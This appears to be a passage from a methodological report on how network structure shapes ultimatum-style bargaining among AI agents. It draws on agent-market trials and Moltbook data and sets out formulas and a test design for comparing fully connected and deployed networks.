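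Models do not always favour an even split. In the buyer-seller negotiations of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), when both sides had full information and could exchange only two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3 per cent of the gains if they moved first and 0.4 per cent if they moved second. With less precise information, the figures were 68.8 and 27.4 per cent. Two messages allow little more than an offer and a reply, so this is close to an ultimatum game.

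With splits this unequal, a sparse network could raise offers substantially, but only if responders began to refuse. Moving first rather than second also made far more difference than any graph did in the ultimatum simulations. If hubs open most negotiations in a deployment, they could gain from moving first, and a developer could easily mistake that gain for an effect of having many partners.

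## Map who bargains with whom in deployed agent systems

The worry that fully connected tests mislead depends on deployed agents dealing mainly with a few regular partners, but no published study appears to have measured who bargains with whom in a working system of AI agents. Passaro and colleagues argue that deployed agents can rarely all meet each other. Designers fix some of the connections, agents search for suitable partners to delegate tasks to, and some agents are far more active than others.

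Trials of agent markets and data from an agent social network support part of this argument. Agents often end up with few partners, but these partners may change from one deal to the next and may have no connection to each other. That matters because in the ultimatum simulations, having four or more partners raised offers mainly when those partners stayed the same and overlapped.

A developer also has to decide which connections to map, because a marketplace may let every agent contact every other while each agent considers only a few partners and closes deals with even fewer.

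### Coordinators and supply chains

In many multi-agent systems, a coordinator assigns work to subordinate agents that have no contact with each other. The graph is a star, or a tree if the subordinates have their own subordinates. With one coordinator and 20 subordinates, the graph has 20 of 210 possible links. The coordinator has 20 partners and each subordinate has one, so the average of 1.9 is a poor summary.

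If the coordinator assigns the work, nobody bargains over a split. The same is true of agents that work together on a single project, such as the swarms that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team directed to build a text-based fantasy game. Bargaining begins when subordinates can ask for a share of something scarce, such as a fee or computing time. If the coordinator needs only some of them, it has most of the power because it can turn to the others, and a test that connects every pair of agents would not show this.

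In a fixed supply chain, each firm buys from a few suppliers and sells to a few customers under long contracts, so its links are few and tend to last. Firms at the same stage seldom trade with each other, but two manufacturers may share most of their suppliers, as neighbours on the square lattice share partners.

Supply chains can also change suddenly. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated small businesses run by AI agents, including a supply chain, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. If that happened in deployment, a manufacturer with two suppliers could be left with one and no alternative, and the developer would need to redraw the map.

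### Open trading floors

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested an open market with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents traded in a Slack channel, where a program called on them in random order. On its turn, an agent could list an item, make an offer for anyone else's item or close a deal. The agents haggled in ordinary language without consulting the employees, who met afterwards to exchange the goods.

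Any agent could approach any other, so the network of possible contacts was complete. The agents closed only 186 deals, so at most 8 per cent of the 2,346 possible pairs traded, and the average agent had at most 5.4 trading partners out of a possible 68. Any market looks sparse when each agent makes only a few deals, so these figures do not show that agents kept to a neighbourhood. If the 186 deals had fallen on pairs at random, only about seven would have been between agents that had already traded with each other.

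The open floor also let buyers compete. In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. In another, an agent using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

Anthropic ran the market four times, twice with Opus alone and twice with a random mix of Opus and Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Together, these differences are about $5, a quarter of the mean price of $20. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices their owners had set.

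A map of an agent market should record which model is at each end of a link, since a difference between two parts of the network may come from the models there. User complaints are unlikely to reveal such a difference. Participants rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

*Project Swap*, Anthropic's more controlled sequel, also used open trading floors. Employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to find them another. Each agent learned its owner's tastes only from a short chat. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their owners' rankings on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to the agents' incomplete knowledge of their owners' tastes, not to how they traded. It then reran every floor dozens of times with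 other models and instructions, and again the model made more difference than the instructions.

Instructions may still have had some effect. Agents told to be tough did slightly better, according to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Financial Times report. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. An agent can do this only if it knows who still lacks a book. On a sparse network it might see only its own partners, so an open floor could make such agents look more generous than they would be in deployment.

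### Search results and first offers

Most online markets are too large for an agent to approach everyone, so search results determine whom it considers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. Customers' agents search for businesses, message them, receive proposals and pay for one. Businesses' agents can reply but cannot approach customers first.

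The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which makes 30,000 possible pairs. In one condition, each customer's agent received only the three businesses that best matched its request, so the market had at most 300 links, or 1 per cent of the possible pairs. In the more realistic condition, agents wrote their own queries and got results in pages of ten.

Most models wrote to only a small fraction of the businesses they were shown, and did not contact more when the list was longer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them. More choice also led to worse purchases. When agents got 100 results instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

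The order in which proposals arrived narrowed the choice further, because agents chose the first one they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business's place in the search results had little effect on the leading models' choices. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

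A buyer's agent that accepts the first proposal is close to a responder in a single ultimatum game, even if it can reach 300 sellers, so sellers have little reason to fear competition. The agent also lacks the lasting neighbours that protect fair splits on a lattice, because it may buy from someone else next time. The closest comparison is Alexander and Skyrms's control, which gave players new partners in every round. Equal division won about as often there as it did among strangers.

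Search could also create lasting neighbourhoods. A ranking that favours nearby businesses, or ones a customer has used before, would keep matching the same agents with each other. A ranking that showed every customer the same three sellers would turn those sellers into hubs.

The size of the networks will depend partly on whether platforms let outside agents in. Bansal and colleagues argue against "walled gardens" and designed their market so that agents can find and contact any business in it. If large platforms instead kept agents inside, there could be many separate, densely connected markets. With 1,000 agents split evenly among ten such platforms, each agent could reach 99 others. A fully connected test would suit this case well if it used about 100 agents rather than 1,000.

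### Hubs and communities on Moltbook

The best data on how large numbers of agents choose their contacts come from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, where they comment and vote on each other's posts. They are not bargaining, and some accounts may belong to people because the site's checks were weak. Moltbook can still show what kind of network forms when agents can contact anyone.

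*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) analyses the first 12 days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) uses data from early February, and *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) covers a much smaller sample. Some of the figures below are calculated from the totals these papers report.

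| What counts as a link | Agents | Average partners | Share of possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting in the same submolt (Price and colleagues) | 10,191 | About 6,300 | 62 per cent |
| Commenting on the other's post (Price and colleagues) | 14,067 | 15 | 0.1 per cent |
| Replying to the other's post or comment (Hou and Ji) | 17,417 | At most 19 | 0.1 per cent |
| Interacting, smaller sample (*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook*) | About 380 | 4 | 1.1 per cent |

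The same platform looks densely connected or extremely sparse depending on what counts as a link. Most of the density in the top row comes from one submolt, m/general, where thousands of agents post without necessarily reading each other. A developer who linked all agents that use the same marketplace would make the same mistake of treating a shared venue as interaction.

The comment network has very large hubs. One account commented on posts by 3,473 others, about a quarter of the network, while no account received comments from more than 423 others. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that 1 per cent of agents accounted for 29 per cent of engagement over 30 days. In a market, agents this active would take part in a large share of all deals and could overturn a convention more easily than other agents.

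Price and colleagues divided the comment network into 56 communities and found that 70 per cent of links ran between them. Although 63 per cent of commenters stayed within one submolt, a commenter who stays within m/general is not in a small neighbourhood.

It is less clear whether an agent's contacts are also linked to each other. Clustering in the smaller sample was 0.109, which the paper calls low, but that is ten times what a random graph with the same share of links would have. Hou and Ji found more clustering than in networks with reshuffled links. But in a sample of 5,000 agents, they found that almost every pattern connecting three agents was rarer than in the reshuffled networks.

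Few of these contacts resemble a bargaining relationship. Only about 1 per cent of the links in the comment network went both ways, compared with 30 to 60 per cent on Reddit according to *Form Without Function* (2026). The 1 per cent figure is probably too low, because Price and colleagues could not see replies to comments. But Hou and Ji included those replies and still found few mutual links, and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) also found less two-way exchange than on Reddit. Relationships also had little time to form, since nearly half the accounts in the data of Price and colleagues posted or commented exactly once.

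Moltbook is therefore sparse, but its agents don't have regular partners. If agents chose bargaining partners in the same way, they would have few partners and little of the repeated contact that fair splits seem to require.

### Drawing the map from logs

A developer can measure a system's bargaining network directly from its logs. Each node should be whatever remembers past deals and makes decisions, so copies of an agent that share one set of notes count as a single agent. The logs should cover a period in which the agents and their instructions stay roughly the same.

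The map should include refused offers as well as closed deals. Otherwise it leaves out pairs of agents that never reach agreement, and their refusals are the best evidence of what responders demand. The developer should weight the link between two agents by the number of negotiations they have had, counting each negotiation once however many offers it contained.

Suppose an agent has closed 100 deals, 70 of them with three partners, and has had 50 negotiations that ended in refusal:

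| Partner | Deals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 4 |
| B | 25 | 3 |
| C | 15 | 3 |
| 30 others, one deal each | 30 | 0 |
| 40 others, one refusal each | 0 | 40 |

**Effective number of partners.** The agent has traded with 33 partners, but most of them hardly matter to it. A better measure is

1/Σsᵢ²

where sᵢ is partner i's share of the agent's dealings. An agent that divides its dealings evenly among k partners gets exactly k. Counting only deals, this agent gets

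1/(0.30² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 30 × 0.01²) = 1/0.178 ≈ 5.6

Including refusals raises the figure to 9.6. The refusals also show that the agent has two kinds of relationship. Its three regular partners refused in 10 of 80 negotiations and the others in 40 of 70, so the overall refusal rate of one third is not typical of either group.

**Share of repeat deals.** The first deal with each of the 33 partners is new, and the other 67 are repeats, so the share is 67 per cent. Even if the agent had picked each partner at random from 100 equally likely ones, about 37 of its 100 deals would have been repeats, and its effective number of partners would have been about 50, below the maximum of 100. The developer should compare the logs with these random-choice figures, because even a fully connected system falls short of the maximum when each agent makes only 100 deals.

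**Clustering.** Suppose A, B and C all deal with each other, but no other two of the 33 partners do. Only 3 of the 528 pairs of partners are then connected, which gives a clustering of 0.006. This makes the agent's neighbourhood look almost random, although 70 per cent of its deals take place inside a tight group. The developer can correct for this by weighting each pair of partners by the product of their shares:

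(0.30 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.15)/0.411 ≈ 0.38

These products sum to 0.411 over all 528 pairs. If we randomly pick two of the agent's deals that were with different partners, this is the chance that those partners also deal with each other.

In a buyer-seller market, the developer should instead measure how much two buyers' sellers overlap. One way is to compare the share of deals each buyer makes with each seller, take the smaller share, and add these up across sellers. If one buyer splits its deals 50:30:20 among sellers X, Y and Z, and another splits them 40:40:20 among X, Y and W, the overlap is 0.4 for X plus 0.3 for Y, or 0.7.

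To find out whether clustering or overlap is unusually high, the developer can use the method of Hou and Ji. They reshuffled the links many times while keeping each agent's number of incoming and outgoing links, then calculated

z = (observed value − average after reshuffling)/standard deviation after reshuffling

A z well above 2 suggests that neighbourhoods are real and not just a result of some agents having many partners. In a buyer-seller market, the reshuffling must keep buyers linked only to sellers.

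The developer should look at both the averages of these measures and how they vary between agents, since a star and a ring can have almost the same average number of partners. Logs from one platform also miss deals that agents make elsewhere, so they understate the agents' alternatives.

### Where full connection is close enough

A fully connected test should be a reasonable guide to a small trading floor like the one in *Project Deal*, where anyone can approach anyone and no ranking steers agents towards particular partners. It should also be a reasonable guide to a closed market whose agents contact every business on offer, as those using Gemini 2.5 Flash did. In the logs of such systems, repeat deals and the effective number of partners should be near what chance would produce, and clustering should be near its value after reshuffling. The test still has to match the deployment in size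 and in what agents can see of each other's deals.

Based on the simulations on random graphs, sparse networks may also be close enough if agents have four or more partners scattered across the network. This is less safe to assume when agents have only two or three partners.

A fully connected test is most likely to mislead in supply chains and other long-term arrangements where partners overlap, and in star networks where one side has all the alternatives. The example agent's 30 one-off deals resemble those in a fully connected test, but its 70 deals with A, B and C do not, so the developer should compare its offers to those three with its offers to everyone else.

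## Design a test that shows whether full connection misleads

The most direct way to find out whether a fully connected test misleads is to run the same agents on a fully connected network and on the network measured in deployment. The difference between the offers made on the two networks is the error of the fully connected test. Further arms (groups of runs with the same settings) can show what causes the error, which helps the developer predict what will happen when the network or the agents change.

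In *Equal status in Ultimatum Games promotes rational sharing*, Han, Cao and colleagues (2018) ran a close equivalent of this test with 321 students. Each student played both roles with four partners a round for 70 rounds. In nine groups, students were arranged in a ring and kept the same partners, while in the other two they got new partners every round. Offers averaged 22.8 out of 100 with lasting partners and 17.8 with new ones. Because only two groups had new partners, the size of this 5-point gap is uncertain, but a test of AI agents should at least be able to detect a gap that large.

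### Keep the number of deals the same

In a test with 100 agents, a fully connected agent meets 99 partners each round, while an agent on a sparse graph meets four. Over 70 rounds, that adds up to 6,930 meetings for the fully connected agent and 280 for the other. If offers fall as agents gain experience, the fully connected agents will offer less partly because they have bargained more.

The test should give each fully connected agent four partners a round, drawn from the whole population each time, so that agents in both arms have 280 meetings over 70 rounds. Stopping the fully connected run after three rounds would also make the number of meetings almost equal, but if agents copy each other once a round, they would then have three chances to copy instead of 70. With four partners a round, any two fully connected agents meet about three times, while each connected pair on the sparse graph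 meets 70 times. The test should keep this difference, because repeated contact is part of what a sparse network changes.

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, where 25 language-model agents discussed political questions. Fully connected agents read 24 other agents' arguments each round, while those on a small-world network (mostly local links with a few shortcuts) read about six. Opinions became more alike under full connection, but the experiment could not show whether this came from the network's structure or from the amount agents read. Results on a second sparse network, where agents also had six or seven partners, did not differ significantly from those on the small-world network.

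### The arms

Five graphs cover the main possibilities:

- Fully connected: each agent gets four random partners every round.
- Random graph: each agent keeps four partners scattered across the population.
- Ring: each agent keeps the two nearest partners on each side, so neighbours share partners.
- Uneven graph: agents have about four partners on average, but a few hubs have many more.
- Deployed graph: agents meet in proportion to the negotiations in the logs, scaled to an average of four a round.

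If the deployed system is too large to copy, the developer should sample whole groups of agents that mostly deal with each other. In a system of 1,000 agents with five partners each, a random sample of 100 would leave agents with an average of only half a partner each.

Experiments with people have already used both random graphs and rings. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* used 108 networks, half of each kind, as well as 168 people who decided alone.

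The developer can then vary whether partners last or change every round, and whether agents copy their partners or anyone in the population. With five graphs, this gives 20 combinations, but eight of them are nearly the same. When everyone has four partners and all of them change every round, it no longer matters whether the graph started as a ring or a random graph. Passaro and colleagues note that such a population behaves like a fully connected one. Copying a current partner is then almost the same as copying a random agent. Counting those eight combinations as one leaves 13.

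These comparisons isolate the main causes:

| Compare | With | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed graph | Fully connected | The total error of the fully connected test |
| Random graph | Fully connected | The effect of lasting partners who do not overlap |
| Ring | Random graph | The effect of overlap between partners |
| Uneven graph | Random graph | The effect of hubs |
| Uneven graph, lasting partners | Uneven graph, new partners | The effect of lasting relationships when some agents are hubs |
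| Ring, copying partners | Ring, copying anyone | The effect of whom agents learn from |

Both arms should use the copying rule closest to the deployment's, except in the last row. A ring also has longer paths between agents than a random graph. To check whether this matters, the developer can add a ring with a few links moved to distant agents, which shortens the paths but keeps most of the overlap.

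On an uneven graph, hubs negotiate more often than other agents, so deals per agent are equal only on average. The version with new partners should therefore be a control in which the graph is rewired.

### Running the test

1. Test each agent alone, recording what it offers a stranger and which offers it accepts.
2. Assign agents to positions at random and draw new random and uneven graphs for each run. On the deployed graph, give each agent the position of its real counterpart.
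3. In each round, let every agent negotiate with each of its partners once as proposer and once as responder. Responders see an offer before they reply.
4. Show agents the same number of past negotiations in every arm, such as the last 40, and let them see as much of other agents' deals as they would in deployment.
5. Every tenth round, let each agent compare its average profit per negotiation with that of one other agent. The more the other agent has earned, the more likely it should be to take over that agent's bargaining notes. Draw the other agent from its partners or from the whole population, depending on the arm.
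6. After round 70, test each agent alone again. Then replace some agents with hard bargainers and continue for another 30 rounds.

If deployed agents share notes instead of copying strategies, each agent should read notes from four others in both learning conditions. Otherwise, agents that learn from everyone would also read more notes. If each agent only buys or only sells, every graph should link buyers only to sellers. If deployed agents can close only some of their deals, the test needs the same limit, or it will leave out the bargaining power that comes from having alternatives.

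An agent can make all its offers for a round in one model call and reply to all the offers it receives in another. A run then takes about 14,000 calls. Running each of the 13 combinations 23 times takes about 4.2 million calls, compared with 3.3 million in Chen's study of group favouritism. A developer with a smaller budget can start with the deployed graph and the fully connected graph, and add the others only if those two give different results.

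Using fewer agents also costs less to run, but it can hide the effect of the network. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015) compared how groups of people agreed on names on different networks. The researchers expected to detect a difference between networks only in groups of at least 24 people.

### Subtract what agents do on their own

The test also needs an arm without interaction, in which agents make offers for 70 rounds and see only their own past offers. Fadel and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the spread of opinions fell by 86 per cent among fully connected agents and by 44 per cent among agents that saw only their own earlier arguments. Without the solo runs, the whole loss would have seemed to result from interaction.

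This arm helps interpret the difference between two graphs by showing whether each one raised or lowered offers. Suppose offers end at 45 on the ring and 30 under full connection. If agents on their own offer 49, both graphs have lowered offers, but the ring has lowered them less. If they offer 35, the ring has raised offers and full connection has lowered them.

The solo arm can also show that agents hardly respond to each other. If they offer 49 alone and 48 or 49 on every graph, the developer should check whether anything can change their offers before concluding that the network has no effect. One way, suggested by Chen's scripted histories, is to show agents a record in which others made low offers and responders accepted them. If their offers then fall, the agents can change, but the runs never produced the conditions for it.

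### What to measure

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Mean offer | Average all offers in the last ten rounds, including refused ones |
| Acceptance threshold | Find the lowest offer an agent accepts at least half the time |
| Rejection rate | Count refusals as a share of all offers, both overall and at each offer level |
| Differences between regions | Check whether partners' offers are more alike than those of random pairs |
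| Dependence on degree | Compare the shares received by agents with few and many partners |
| Time to settle | Find the first round after which the ten-round average stays within 2 points of its final value |
| Resistance to hard bargainers | Find the smallest share of them that lowers the other agents' mean offer by 10 points in half the runs |

To measure thresholds, the developer can send each agent offers from 5 to 50 points in random order, repeating each offer several times. Every offer should go to a separate copy of the agent, so that the test offers do not become part of its experience. Chen tested agents this way, using separate calls that shared no memory.

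For differences between regions, let oᵢ be agent i's average offer and ō the average over all agents. A simple measure is

r = average of (oᵢ − ō)(oⱼ − ō) over all linked pairs / variance of oᵢ

The value of r is near 0 when partners are no more alike than random pairs, and 1 when all agents make the same offer as their partners but offers differ between groups. Suppose every agent in one half of a 100-agent ring offers 30 and every agent in the other half offers 50. The mean is 40, the same as if everyone offered 40. But only six of the 200 links join agents from different halves, so r is 0.94. Shuffling the agents' positions many times shows how large r could be by chance.

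The developer should record each agent's best alternative as well as its number of partners. Runs that never settle should count as taking longer than the last round, because leaving them out would make slow networks look faster.

Hard bargainers could, for example, always offer 10 and refuse anything below 50. The developer can make 5, 10, 20 and then 40 per cent of the agents hard bargainers, placing them first at random and then as hubs. Their own offers should be left out of the average. The resulting limit will be rough, because running 200 simulations for each share, as Passaro and colleagues did, would cost far more with live models.

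### How many runs

Agents in the same run influence each other, so 100 agents are not 100 independent results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls the mistake of treating them as independent "pseudoreplication" and recommends reducing each run to one number before comparing arms. Suppose the offers of two agents in the same run have a correlation of 0.3. The 100 agents then carry as much information about the mean as

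100/(1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3

independent agents. Adding agents to a run therefore helps much less than adding runs.

The number of runs depends on how much their mean offers vary. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference the developer wants to detect, each arm needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

runs. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. If runs vary by 6 points and the difference is 5 points, this gives

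n = 2 × 7.84 × 36/25 ≈ 22.6

or 23 runs per arm. Other goals need different numbers:

| Goal, if runs vary by 6 points | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| Detect a difference of 5 points | 23 |
| Detect a difference of 5 points while correcting for six comparisons | 35 |
| Detect a difference of 3 points | 63 |
| Detect that changing the copying rule alters the graph's effect by 5 points | 46 |
| Show that two arms differ by less than 5 points, if they are really equal | 25 |

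The last row matters to a developer who hopes to keep using the fully connected test. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, especially with few runs. Chen therefore used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen limit.

The standard deviation of 6 points is an assumption, so the developer needs a pilot to measure it, but a small pilot gives a poor estimate. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 6, the true value could plausibly be between 4 and 11, and at 11 each arm would need about 76 runs. *When is Enough Enough?* (2026) proposes adding runs until each new one hardly changes the estimated variance relative to the mean. The developer should decide when to stop without looking at the difference between arms, to avoid stopping because the result looks good. For comparison, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent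 Social Simulations* (2025) used 30 runs of a simulated online forum.

Pairing runs can reduce how many are needed. The developer uses the same random seed in each arm, so that both start with the same agents and first offers, and analyses the difference within each pair. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found that this gave more precise comparisons for the same amount of computing in an economic simulation. If the correlation between paired runs is 0.5, the formula above gives 12 pairs instead of 23 runs per arm. With no correlation, pairing brings no benefit but does little harm. Paired runs with language models may have little correlation, because the models' answers can vary even when the seed is the same.

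### Is the experiment valid?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out six criteria for experiments with societies of language-model agents. Its audit of 576 such studies found that 91 per cent failed at least one criterion. The criteria are mainly for studies that draw conclusions about people, so some need adapting for a test of the agents themselves.

| Criterion | Requirement | In a bargaining test |
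|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | Use the mix of models and instructions found in deployment |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what others do, instead of to a summary by the researcher | Use real offers and refusals |
| Memory | Agents keep and update their own records | Use the same kind of notes as in deployment |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not dictate the result | Leave out instructions to be fair or tough unless deployed agents have them |
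| Unawareness | Agents do not know what the experiment is about | Describe the real task and do not name the game |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with real data instead of a theoretical model | Compare offers on the deployed graph with those in the logs |

A test that breaks these rules can produce a result that disappears under better conditions. In one simulation of fake news, the prompt told agents to favour information that matched their beliefs. When the auditors removed that instruction, the share of agents believing the fake news fell from 56 to 33 per cent.

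Unawareness is the hardest criterion for this test to meet. The auditors showed each study's instructions to six recent models and asked them to infer its purpose. The models recognised ultimatum and dictator games about 95 per cent of the time, and none of the studies of these games met the criterion. A developer can run the same check on a draft prompt. If models also recognise the real task, such as splitting a delivery margin with a partner who can refuse, disguising it would make the test less realistic. In that case, the test prompt should be no easier to recognise than the deployed one.

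The goal in the prompt needs the same care. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a purchasing agent that must "get a good deal" while also trying to help the supplier's agent. Telling it to maximise points would replace this conflict with a much simpler goal. They also suggest reconstructing a deployed system's state from its logs and replaying it with changes. A developer could replay a market twice from the same moment, once with each agent's usual partners and once with random ones.

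Small changes in wording can also affect the results. When Chen rewrote the prompts in plain prose, past interaction no longer affected group favouritism in some small and mid-sized models. The developer should therefore repeat the main comparison with at least one other wording.

### Errors and their direction

| Error | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Fully connected agents negotiate more often | Their offers move further from where they started, so the graph may seem to matter more than it does |
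| Too few rounds | Offers stay near the agents' starting habit, so the graph seems to matter too little |
| The same model in every seat | Offers vary too little, and the test misses conflicts between models |
| A prompt that names the game | Offers move towards textbook figures in every arm, so agents look too fair and the graph seems to matter too little |
| Agents play both roles, but have only one in deployment | Offers are probably too low |
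| Reporting only averages | Local norms stay hidden, so the worst deals look better than they are |
| Counting agents instead of runs | The developer finds too many differences that are only chance |

The 2018 experiment by Han and colleagues shows why the number of rounds matters. Offers began at about 50 in both conditions. The gap between lasting and new partners was 3.9 points in the first 35 rounds and 6.2 points in the last 35, so a shorter experiment would have understated it. Language models may need fewer rounds, but the number varies by model. In Chen's experiments, some models showed the full effect of past interaction after two rounds, while in others the effect was still growing after ten.

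Roles may affect offers more than the graph does. In the last 35 rounds, people with lasting partners who played both roles offered 19.2 on average. In the last 30 rounds of the 2017 experiment by Han and colleagues, where each person kept one role, the average was 43.3. These were separate experiments, but the difference is about four times the largest gap between lasting and new partners. Han and colleagues suggest that people who only respond must raise their thresholds to earn more, while those who play both roles concentrate on their own offers.

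A test that uses a single model can understate or overstate how much the graph would matter in a mixed market. A model that always offers half would hide any effect of the graph, while one that copies what it sees could exaggerate it. Varying only the instructions may not reproduce a market's variety. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried three personas in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the results hardly changed, so the developer may also need different models.

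### When to rely on a fully connected result

The table below gives the most likely answer for a developer who has results only from a fully connected test. It assumes the test and deployment have the same models, population size, learning rule and visibility.

"Too low" means that agents look less fair in the test than they would be in deployment. Agents that always copy their best-paid partner are the important exception. If their earnings depend little on luck, the test may show offers that are too high. Most of the evidence comes from simple simulated players, so the conclusions about language models are predictions that the arms above can check.

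| How agents learn | Whom they deal with | If deals are private | If deals are public | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do not learn | Lasting or new partners | Reliable after weighting each pair of models by how often it meets | The same | Follows from fixed behaviour |
| From their own deals | Lasting partners | Unreliable, direction unclear | Unreliable, but the error is probably smaller | Mixed results from simple learners, people and language models |
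| By copying partners | Lasting partners who overlap | Unreliable, usually too low | Probably too low, but by less | Simple players |
| By copying partners | Two or three lasting partners who do not overlap | Unreliable, probably too low | Probably too low, but by less | Simple players |
| By copying partners | Four or more lasting partners who do not overlap | Roughly reliable, perhaps slightly too low | Roughly reliable | Simple players |
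| By copying anyone, or through retraining on pooled deals | Lasting partners | Roughly reliable, perhaps slightly too low | Roughly reliable | Simple players |
| In any of these ways | New random partners each time | Reliable if agents are about equally active | The same | Simple players, and language models agreeing on words |
| In any way, or not at all | Partners they choose from competing offers | Unreliable, splits look too equal | Unreliable in the same direction, probably by more | Bargaining theory and people |
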